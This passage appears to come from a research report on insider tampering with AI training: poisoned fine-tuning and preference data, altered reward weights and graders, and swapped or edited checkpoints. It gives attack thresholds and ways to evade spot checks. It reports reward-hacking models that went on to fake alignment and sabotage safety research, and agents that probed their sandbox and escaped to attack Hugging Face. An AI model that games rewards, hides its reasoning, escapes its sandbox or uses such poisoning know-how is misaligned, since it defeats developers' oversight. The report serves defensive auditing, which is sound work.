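| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a fraction q of the examples is poisoned, a reviewer has to read about 3/q randomly chosen examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. When q is 0.01%, that is 30,000 examples, which would take 500 hours at a minute each.

Adding clean examples to a dataset makes the poison harder to find without making it much less effective, because the number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant. In the German experiment, 90 of the 100,000 examples (0.09%) were poisoned, and a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had a 59% chance of seeing at least one. If about 90 would also be enough in a dataset of a million, a size Souly and colleagues did not test in fine-tuning, that chance would fall to 9%.

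These calculations assume that the reader recognises every poisoned example they see. If the reader recognises only a fraction r of them, q in the formula becomes r times q. In the 3.125% case, a reader who recognises one poisoned example in ten has a 27% chance of catching at least one, compared with 96% for a reader who recognises them all. This model is still optimistic because it treats recognition as random. Some poisoned examples look suspicious only as a group, and a reader who sees one of them in a random sample has nothing to compare it with.

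An AI monitor can read the whole dataset, which removes the sampling problem, but it can raise too many false alarms to investigate. In each of Lamerton and Roger's three mixtures, two ordinary conversations got the top rating, or roughly 2% of the clean data. If the same monitor read a million examples, 100 of them poisoned, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms and perhaps 40 genuine ones. No investigator could treat each of those as an emergency. Cleaner data or a more specific question would reduce the false alarms, but a developer that doesn't know what it is looking for can't make the question very specific.

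Sampling by contributor, delivery and date is a much stronger check than sampling the whole dataset at random, provided that the records of who supplied what are accurate. Suppose the 100 poisoned examples all came from one contributor, who supplied 2,000 in total. They make up 0.01% of the million examples but 5% of that contributor's work, so a reviewer who reads 100 of that contributor's examples has a 99% chance of seeing at least one that is poisoned.

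### What the route leaves behind

Unlike a spoken instruction or a brief change to a running server, poisoned training data has to exist as files before it can work. A person or program wrote those files, and if the company versions its datasets, an investigator can compare successive versions to find exactly which examples someone added or changed. Those examples will usually be a small part of the dataset.

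Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This advantage is weaker against an insider, who may still have permission to edit the dataset when the inspection begins. The defender keeps the advantage only if there is a copy of the dataset that the insider cannot change.

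Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage where data can be written once and never altered, and a log of every filter and transformation. They also recommend regularly checking the data against stored hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. For synthetic data, they would record which model generated each example. This matters for developers that train on model-written responses, as the Olmo 3 team did.

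*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, includes tamper-proof tracking of *all* training data in its preferred plan. Its author suspects that frontier companies do not yet do this, but that is an outsider's guess, and the companies have published too little to confirm or refute it.

The note also suggests using the saved data to guide audits of the finished model. This could be valuable because Lamerton and Roger's auditors made no progress until they knew whom the model favoured. Poisoned examples that teach a model to favour someone will often name that person, so an investigator who finds a few of them may learn both the name and the condition, and can then use them in the audit.

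An archive that holds only the approved dataset can miss poisoned data, because an insider could point the training job at a different file. The training software should therefore hash the data it reads and save the hash where neither the data engineers nor the researchers can edit it. Authorship records need similar care. A vendor may deliver data under its own name rather than the annotator's, and an AI agent's edits may carry the name of whoever started the agent. An investigator could then have the file and still not know who wrote it.

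## Altering preference data and reward models

A reader may notice something odd in the text written for a poisoned fine-tuning example. An insider can alter preference data without writing anything, by reversing the label that marks the better of two responses. Both responses are still genuine, and the record looks like an honest judge's unusual opinion.

### From labels to behaviour

Developers usually interpret preference labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each response a score, the reward r, and assumes that a judge's choice between A and B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

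P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a larger gap brings the probability closer to 100%. Conversely, if a fraction P of judges prefer A, the reward gap is ln(P / (1 − P)).

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Engineers adjust its weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the assistant to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the assistant as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. A setting usually written β controls the size of the penalty. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give the exact optimum:

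probability of a response ∝ (its probability under the reference model) × exp(r / β)

With a large β the assistant stays close to the reference model, and with a small β the rewards dominate.

Direct preference optimization rearranges the formula for the optimal model to express a response's reward as β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The shared term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so engineers can train the assistant directly on the preference labels. In theory, this method reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a reward model, so switching to it makes a developer no safer from altered labels.

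### Reversing a few labels

Suppose that 1% of a preference dataset consists of questions about one company. In each record, response A is even-handed and response B flatters the company, and A is preferred in 90% of the honest labels. The reward gap between A and B is ln 9, or 2.20. An insider then reverses a random quarter of these labels, which is only 0.25% of the labels in the dataset. A is now preferred in 70% of the topic's labels, and the gap falls to 0.85.

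The effect on the assistant depends on β. The table assumes that the reference model is equally likely to give either response.

| Topic labels reversed | Share of all labels | Labels preferring A | Reward gap | Assistant gives A (β = 1) | Assistant gives A (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 0.25% | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 42% | −0.32 | 42% | 4% |

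When β is 1, the assistant reproduces the proportions in the labels. When β is 0.1, the value Kusaka and colleagues used in their training runs, reversing a quarter of the labels makes almost no difference. But once a small majority of the labels favour the flattering response, the assistant gives it 96% of the time. Real training stops short of the theoretical optimum, so the change would probably be more gradual.

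Developers commonly judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the preferred response in comparisons kept out of training. Reversing a quarter of the labels on questions about the company doesn't change this accuracy, because a gap of 0.85 still puts A above B. Reversing 60% puts B above A, and accuracy on those questions falls from 90% to 10%. But they are only 1% of the data, so overall accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points. The standard error is about 0.95 points for a reward model that is right about 73% of the time on a test set of 2,200 comparisons, so a manager could reasonably ignore the drop.

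The same test set would contain about 22 comparisons concerning the company, and the altered model would get about two of them right instead of 20. Anyone who checked that topic separately would notice the drop, provided the test labels were clean. If the insider reversed labels before a colleague set some aside for testing, the altered model would agree with many of the reversed test labels, and the drop would look much smaller even on that topic.

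A developer can catch the smaller change by comparing the labels with those from an earlier delivery, topic by topic. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, the 1,000 about the company would move from 90% to 70% in favour of A, which is more than ten times the sampling error. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which company to check, because a program can group the prompts by subject and compare every group.

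The same pattern can have innocent causes, such as new annotators or revised instructions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a systematic shift in the raters can enter the reward model and then alter the assistant without tampering. An investigator can therefore use a per-topic comparison to decide where to look, but needs the edit history to establish whether anyone changed the labels.

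Checking for reversed labels is simpler if a fixed rule produced them. In the Olmo 3 reasoning model's preference data, the larger model's response was always preferred, so a program can find every reversed pair if it has a record of which model wrote each response.

### What the poisoning experiments found

Most published experiments plant a backdoor. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr imagined a malicious annotator who wants a secret word that switches off the assistant's safety training. They took about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset on harmlessness, added the word to some of the prompts and reversed the labels on those comparisons.

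Poisoning 212 records, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the word from 73.3% to 42.5%. On ordinary prompts, its accuracy was 74.5%, slightly higher than a clean reward model's 73.1%.

Planting the backdoor in the assistant took roughly ten times as many poisoned records, about 5% of the total. When the poison was confined to prompts about murder, 3% was enough, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other subjects. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the method resists poisoning because it already has to cope with honest disagreement between annotators. They also say that poisoning 5% may be impractical for an attacker. That seems right for one annotator among hundreds, but not for a data engineer who can edit the whole dataset. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights and assumed that nobody checks the labels.

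In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison of 22 open models with up to 32 billion weights, which they trained using direct preference optimization. In 3% of the training pairs, they edited the preferred response to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added a trigger sentence to the prompt. The trigger raised the rate of mentions by an average of 82 percentage points in one Qwen model with 14 billion weights, but by less than one point in a Yi model with 9 billion. Without the trigger, most of the models' rates stayed within two points of a clean model's.

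Size did not consistently protect against the attack. In a related test, a training method designed for mislabelled data reduced the attack's average score only from 30.0 to 28.6. This is unsurprising, because random errors tend to cancel out, while an insider's changes all push in the same direction.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%, and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with that share. Their formula suggests that very small amounts of poison have little effect, contrary to their conclusion that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model. For mentions of Tesla in the most susceptible model, poisoning 0.1% of the data multiplies the rate by about 1.2, while poisoning 3% multiplies it by about 100. In a dataset of 160,000 pairs, 0.1% is 160 records, more than Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in supervised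 fine-tuning. The triggers and behaviours differ too much for a strict comparison, but backdoors do look harder to plant through preference training.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested a bias that needs no trigger. They took 400 preference pairs in which a model recommended one of two jobs to a named person, and reversed a growing share of the labels that went against gender stereotypes. They fine-tuned five existing reward models on the altered pairs, then used each one to choose the responses for training an assistant. As the share rose, the assistants' job recommendations followed the stereotypes substantially more often, and so did their film recommendations, even though the altered data did not cover films. A bias that spreads to other subjects does more harm, but it also gives an evaluator more chances to find it.

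Kusaka and colleagues studied an annotator who can change only labels. Reversing 5% of the labels in a large dataset, chosen to favour long answers, roughly doubled the average length of a Llama 2 model's responses. They then calculated a different set of reversals, about 30% smaller, that should produce nearly the same reward model. With this set, the answers were still 87% longer than normal. A smaller set can work because many different sets of labels lead to the same reward model when labels greatly outnumber the features it uses. On a small dataset, the calculation did not reduce the number of reversals. A developer deciding how many labels to accept from an untrusted source should therefore assume that an attacker may need fewer reversals than a simple attack would.

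Reversing labels is still a limited attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains that an attacker who can only reverse labels cannot add new comparisons, and that the effect of a single reversal on the finished assistant is hard to predict. A data engineer who can add whole records has much more control.

### How much reaches the assistant

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning weakens or strengthens a bias in the reward model. Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that it weakens the bias. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports something similar for direct preference optimization. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the models learned to prefer responses hostile to AI when a trigger was present, and their benchmark scores still improved. But that preference only partly carried over to the responses they wrote to new prompts.

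*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), a paper by three Google researchers, uses the same kind of planted signal defensively, to help customers find out whether an AI provider secretly trains on their documents. A customer would put rare markers in some documents and give good feedback whenever the model answered those in an odd style, such as with a string of emoji. If the provider trained on this material, the marker should make the odd style slightly more likely. Chen and colleagues made such records 1% of the data and trained 100 models for each of two datasets, half of them with access to the documents. On one dataset, the test caught 67% of the models that had access and wrongly flagged 10% of those that didn't. The effect was weak but detectable with a statistical test, and the paper describes reinforcement learning as a "lossy transmission process".

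*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if labellers tend to favour responses that agree with the user, which is a common bias, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training can then make the assistant more agreeable than it was before.

The formula for the optimum may explain much of the disagreement, because it multiplies the probability a response already had. Assistants often agree with users, so training has plenty of agreement to reinforce, whereas they almost never answer a document with a string of emoji, so training can rarely reward it. If this explanation is right, altered labels are better at exaggerating an existing tendency than at installing a strange new one. A slant towards a company is probably closer to an existing tendency, so the high thresholds in the backdoor experiments may make developers too confident.

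### Who could make the change, and what it leaves behind

As with fine-tuning examples, data engineers and post-training researchers can probably change any label, and saved versions of the dataset would show which ones they changed. The vendor may also have a copy of the labels it originally delivered, which an insider at the developer can't easily alter.

If an AI model labels the preference data, an insider could instead change the model's instructions, which would affect every later label. This would leave behind a set of edited instructions short enough for a colleague to read.

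Editing the reward model requires access to training code and checkpoints, so researchers and training-infrastructure engineers are the most likely people to do it. Users don't interact with the reward model, and the company may have no reason to keep it after training, but deleting it would destroy the best evidence of the edit. If the company keeps both the reward model and the preference labels, a colleague can train a second reward model on the same labels and compare the scores. A large, consistent difference on one subject would suggest that something other than the labels influenced the original model.

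Auditors can also test a reward model directly. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 prompts, each with two responses of similar content, only one of which contained the keyword "AI". Three reward models built to resist bias all favoured the responses with the keyword, and one did so in 96.8% of pairs. Nobody had edited the reward models, but the assistant under training had written the responses in their training data, and those that mentioned AI were generally better. An auditor who finds a bias still has to find out whether it came from an edit, from altered labels, or from an AI model that influenced its own training data.

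Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward model, so there is none to edit or test. An auditor can still calculate the implied reward by comparing the trained assistant's probabilities with the reference model's, if the company kept both checkpoints.

The smallest edit is to the reward weights, the numbers that set how much each reward signal counts. (These are separate from the model's own weights.) Developers usually train on several signals. They may score accuracy, safety, style and user approval separately, multiply each score by its weight, and add the results. A researcher who runs the training job can presumably change a reward weight in a configuration file.

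Gaebler and colleagues shifted models' political lean by changing weights in the reward used to select training responses. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 scoring criteria, used 89 of them, and added the weighted scores into a single reward. They then raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, or did the reverse, and trained three open models with 12 to 20 billion parameters to imitate the highest-scoring responses. The models' political lean moved across a range comparable to the differences between existing commercial and open models. It also moved on topics left out of training. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, so a manager watching them would have had little reason to look further. Full reinforcement learning might give different results.

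Gaebler and colleagues present this as a way to make training more transparent, and it does that for a defender, because a reviewer can read a list of 89 named weights and ask why one of them changed. In the reward they fitted for one model, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy, and they could see and correct it. When they refitted their scoring system to the gender-biased labels, it passed on far less of the bias than ordinary reward models did, because none of its criteria recorded which gender benefited.

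A weight change is easy to see if the training system saves the configuration it actually used, but the motive is much harder to establish. Researchers constantly adjust these weights to improve a model, so someone who wants a political slant can describe the change as routine tuning and have it approved. A reviewer can't check a weight against a correct value, as they could check a label against the judge's original choice. The reviewer therefore needs to see how the model's behaviour changed on particular subjects before approving the new weight.

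### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its reward signals and accidentally released an assistant that flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides praising users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

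The offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, even though its published specification discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against the testers' unease and decided to release the model.

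The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was fully live for about two days before the first correction, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

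Nobody has shown that anyone intended this, and OpenAI's explanation is plausible. It is still worrying for defenders, because several kinds of review failed to stop it. The trial may have made release more likely, because it measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. An insider's change could pass the same trial if it pleased users.

Banerjee and Aarne warn that users could shift a model through their ratings, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) provides some experimental support. In its experiments, a user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers taught a model false facts and insecure coding habits once the votes were used in preference training. An employee who can edit the stored votes would not need to hold the conversations. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

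OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. Those tests should catch another sycophantic update but would not catch a slant towards one company, which would show up in far fewer conversations and probably draw fewer complaints.

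## Altering reinforcement-learning environments and graders

An RL environment usually rewards a result, such as whether a program works after the model tries to repair it, whereas preference labels and thumbs-up ratings record someone's opinion of a response. An insider who alters an environment doesn't have to write examples of the behaviour they want, because the model produces them itself.

### The parts of an environment

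Suppose the model has to fix a bug. The task is the written bug report, and the tools let the model read files, edit them and run commands. The starting state is the faulty software and everything else on the machine. The grader runs tests on the edited software and returns a reward, and the stopping rule determines when the attempt ends.

A change to any of these parts, even the time limit, can change what the model learns. If the starting state includes the answers by mistake, the model can earn its reward by finding them. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion weights to work as a team of up to nine agents across 147 environments. An attempt ended when the environment ended it, when the lead agent sent a final message, or when time ran out. The time limit gave the agents a reason to divide the work, since a team could earn more in the time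 available by working in parallel.

All the agents shared one reward, based on what the team achieved. During training, the share of attempts that included peer review rose from 40% to 67%, although the reward did not specifically favour it. The agents also became less likely to report problems to humans in two of three test scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing in training rewarded such reports, but they have not tested this. If they are right, an insider could weaken a behaviour by removing the environments that reward it, and a reviewer who read only the remaining environments would find nothing wrong with them.

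### How a reward becomes a behaviour

In one common training method, the model makes several attempts at the same task. The training software compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the tokens in an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If one attempt in eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38, so a rare success has a large influence. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from their rewards.

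A grader can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries occasionally. If a shortcut appears in 1% of attempts, roughly 770 of 10,000 groups of eight attempts would include it. Each reward makes the shortcut more common in later groups.

### What a reviewer has to work out

A grader is harder to review than fine-tuning data, in which a reviewer can read the planted answer directly. The reviewer of a grader has to read code and work out which attempts it would reward, including attempts its author did not anticipate.

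Graders can reward wrong solutions even when nobody has tampered with them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested this by asking AI models to write repairs that would pass the tests for 49 public bug-fixing tasks without solving the problem. The study then compared how each passing repair and the official fix behaved on further inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 found a repair that passed but behaved differently in 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8% on average. Some of these differences may be harmless, but in 8.2% and 21.8% of the tasks respectively, the difference affected a case that the bug report described.

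Faulty repairs also end up in training data. Rajan checked 873 repairs that a public dataset had included because they passed their tests. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong. One passed its tests despite removing security checks from the part of a program that issues login tokens. A model trained on that repair would learn to imitate the insecure code.

There is no sign that anyone planted these faults, but they make deliberate ones harder to recognise. An investigator who finds that a security test is missing has good evidence that the grader is weak, but almost no evidence of whether someone weakened it on purpose.

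Asking another AI model to review the tests is a poor substitute for running them. When Rajan had a model judge whether new tests would block the faulty repairs, 30 of the 61 approvals he could check by running the code were wrong. It is less clear how much weak tests affect training. Rajan makes no claim about this, but cites a preregistered experiment that found a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out coding problems. The model could still have learned a bad habit that those problems didn't test.

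### Poisoned tasks with an honest grader

An insider can also alter the tasks without changing the grader. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, tested this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a fixed program checks the answers to mathematics, science or coding problems. They added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, roughly 1.5% to 2.4% of the total. They trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights each.

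With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave harmful responses in 60.5% to 76.3% of tests, compared with 10.7% to 25.8% for models trained only on clean data. Without the trigger, the two groups' safety scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and their scores on ordinary problems by at most 1.4. Guo and colleagues report that 200 poisoned prompts were enough regardless of dataset size. Souly and colleagues found something similar for supervised fine-tuning.

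A developer that checked only the grader's code for changes would have missed this attack. Reading the task data would have worked better, because the poisoned prompts contained harmful requests. Commercial models are much larger than these five, and their later training might weaken the backdoor.

### What else a model learns when cheating pays

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when its training rewards reward hacking. Their coding environments had loopholes that let a model earn the reward for passing the tests without solving the problem.

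According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models were rewarded for passing coding tests but went on to cooperate with malicious actors, pretend to be aligned, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research. The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its system prompt during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

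Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time. They also scored worse on a set of misalignment tests, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts, so a developer can't assume that they will always work.

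In a further experiment, researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. When questioned, the model seemed to agree. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. An auditor therefore can't find out what an environment taught a model just by asking the model what it thinks of cheating.

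These findings are limited evidence about deliberate tampering. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied an accidental route, and their prompts, like those in the replication, included hints about the loopholes. The resulting misbehaviour was broad, which gives evaluators many chances to notice it. That would be a problem for an insider who wants a narrow slant, but the same route might be enough for one who only wants to make a model less trustworthy. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that small changes to the company's normal training have not readily produced subtle or coherent misalignment. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic warns that the study used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

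### A grader that could read the model's reasoning

Developers check the reasoning a model writes before its answer for signs that it intends to misbehave. If the grader also has access to this reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its reward. Anthropic (2025) said in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued its practice of not training on this reasoning.

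In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the RL episodes used to train Mythos Preview. The affected environments covered computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and technical problems. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it affected 7.8% of episodes in the training of Claude Opus 4.7.

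Anthropic did not say when it found the error. It published the system card for Opus 4.6 in early February, about two months before the disclosure, so the error went uncorrected through that model's training and release. Anthropic may have known about the error for some of those two months.

This was at least the second time Anthropic had accidentally trained against a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the research organisation Redwood Research. An earlier error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research speculates that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake.

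It also estimates that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward code. By the spot-check formula for poisoned examples, 100 random samples would almost certainly include an affected episode at a rate of 8%. The smaller error would have been much harder to find this way. The inspector would also have to know that the reasoning should not be there.

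Anthropic does not know how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test of that ability, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview, though no evidence links the rise to the error. An insider who exposed the reasoning on purpose could weaken a safeguard without visibly changing how the model treats its users.

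### Tracing behaviour back to training

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated machines and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Signs of trouble had appeared earlier, during training. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes a spreadsheet task from 8 May that linked to files on Google Drive. The sandbox blocked Google Drive, so the model could not complete the task as set, and it began probing the server that controlled its internet access.

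Understanding AI reports that OpenAI was unaware of what was happening for most of the two months before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) differs slightly, reporting that one internal team saw in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what this activity meant.

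OpenAI later found from its records that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code during a training run that contributed to the main model involved in the attack. Training had then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to the attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview sometimes got round restrictions. Anthropic attributes this mainly to accidental generalisation, but thinks errors in building its environments may also have played a part.

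Both companies had access to their own training records and were looking for an accidental cause, which nobody had reason to disguise. Suspected tampering would be harder to investigate.

### Records that make an investigation possible

The most basic record is a saved version of every environment, including its task data, tools, starting files, grader, stopping rule and training prompts. Developers have legitimate reasons to change the set of environments during training. Anthropic added several to Mythos Preview's training after an internal pilot revealed unwanted behaviour, so an archive from the first day would have been out of date. Each episode needs a record of the environment version that produced it, so that an investigator can match a change in behaviour to a particular edit.

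Training prompts are easy to overlook because the finished product doesn't use them. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time under a training prompt that encouraged it, and almost never without it. A tester who didn't have that prompt could easily conclude that the models had never learned to cheat.

Reward logs should record the grader's exact input as well as its score. Scores alone would not have revealed that Anthropic's reward code could read the reasoning. Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a saved episode, reruns the grader, and checks whether the reward changes. If it does, and the grader normally gives the same score for the same input, the grader has access to information it shouldn't.

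Investigators also need complete transcripts of the model's attempts, because the behaviour may not be recorded anywhere else. Rajan could not resolve two suspicious tasks because his run had saved only excerpts of the repairs.

Automated monitors can search far more transcripts than people can. When Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on realistic reward hacks, the component flagged about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alert. It missed one because an inoculation prompt had described the behaviour as permissible. After a model repeatedly rewrote detectable examples using the monitor's feedback, about 40% fell below the alert threshold, although Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard. These tests concern models that game a grader. If an insider changes the grader to reward a bad result directly, the transcript may look like honest work, and a monitor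 would need a separate description of what the environment is supposed to reward.

The best way to establish whether an environment caused a behaviour is to train the model again without that environment, or with a repaired version. Jose and Stastny did this by closing the loopholes in theirs. They also repeated each condition four or five times, because results varied between runs with the same settings. The misalignment scores of the ordinary cheating models, for example, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. With only one comparison run, an investigator could wrongly blame or clear the environment.

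Removing environments and retraining to find the cause of a behaviour quickly becomes expensive for a large training run. With 147 environments and no reason to suspect any particular one, removing them one at a time would take 147 comparisons. If a single environment were responsible, an investigator could instead remove half of them, see whether the behaviour disappeared, and keep dividing the half that contained the cause. This would take about eight rounds, or 40 training runs with five repeats of each. A smaller model would make that affordable, but it might not learn the same behaviour.

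## Replacing or editing the checkpoint before release

All the routes described so far work through training, so the insider has to get data, labels or a grader past colleagues and then wait for a training run. An insider with write access to the storage that holds the finished checkpoint can skip these steps and either replace the model or alter some of its weights. The company's archived training data will contain no trace of the change.

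### Between the last training update and launch

Before release, engineers choose a checkpoint, often merge it with others, and export it. A large company presumably then copies the exported files to its serving clusters, the groups of machines that run the model for users.

Merging usually takes a weighted average of several models' weights. If five models contribute equally, an alteration to one of them shrinks to a fifth of its size. Exporting often lowers the precision by rounding each weight to the nearest value that a coarser number format can hold, so almost every weight changes slightly.

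| Step | Normal effect on the weights | What a colleague can check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a checkpoint | None, but it decides which file goes forward | Whether the file's hash matches the one saved during training |
| Merging | Nearly all change | Whether a second merge of the same inputs gives the same result |
| Lowering precision | Nearly all change slightly | Whether a second conversion with the same settings gives the same result |
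| Converting formats | Often none, but the layout changes | Whether both files contain the same values once loaded |
| Copying to serving clusters | None, though the copy may be in pieces | Whether each piece has the same hash before and after |

An insider could substitute a different checkpoint at any of these steps. Comparing hashes reliably shows whether a file was copied intact, but it can't verify a merge or a conversion, because any change to a file changes its hash. If a company merges or converts the model between training and serving, the hash recorded after training won't match the one on the serving cluster, whether or not anyone has tampered with the model.

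If the developer tests the full-precision checkpoint and then ships a lower-precision build, nobody has tested the file that users get. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) edited Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, so that a trigger made it produce a fixed marker. After conversion to 8-bit numbers, the model produced only about the first two-thirds of the marker. The conversion happened to damage this backdoor, but it would not protect against a change made afterwards.

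### A model trained somewhere else

In a substitution, or "model swap", someone trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the approved one with it. Everything known about poisoning applies to the substitute, but no colleague has reviewed its training data. If the substitute is the approved model with some further training, it will probably share nearly all of the original's abilities, and ordinary tests may not distinguish the two.

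*SilentCall* (2026), a study of AI agents with hidden backdoors, compared poisoned models with clean models trained on the same data minus the poisoned half. Both scored similarly on standard evaluations. The poisoned models' weights had moved further from the base model, but the researchers could see this only because they had the clean models for comparison. A developer would need a second training run to make the same comparison, and most insiders would presumably poison less than half the data.

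The number of changed weights is by itself a poor guide to whether a model was poisoned. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model in several ways. Poisoned training changed 97% to nearly 100% of the weights, while clean training changed 69% to nearly 100%.

Substituting a checkpoint requires more work from the insider than editing a file. An insider who trains the substitute outside the company first needs a copy of the weights, so controls against theft also help prevent substitution. Training it inside the company uses computing time that somebody else may notice, and the job should leave a record.

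### Changing selected weights

Direct editing changes selected weights without a training run. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to study where language models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). Their experiments suggested that particular matrices in the middle layers store facts, and they tested this by editing those matrices.

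They treated such a matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is a list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle. Multiplying it by W gives the value, which represents what the model recalls about that subject, such as its being in Seattle. To make the model recall Paris instead, the editor needs a matrix that returns a new value v\* for the key k\* and disturbs other keys as little as possible. In the simplest version, the new matrix is

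W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*)

The added term is an outer product, a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which gives a full matrix of rank one. When the model looks up k\*, the old value cancels and leaves v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀk) / (k\*ᵀk\*)

The fraction measures how much k overlaps with k\*. If there is no overlap, the output stays the same, and if the fraction is 0.1, the output changes by a tenth of the full amount. This is why such edits are narrow but can also affect similar subjects. The full method also adjusts for the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the edit changes their outputs less.

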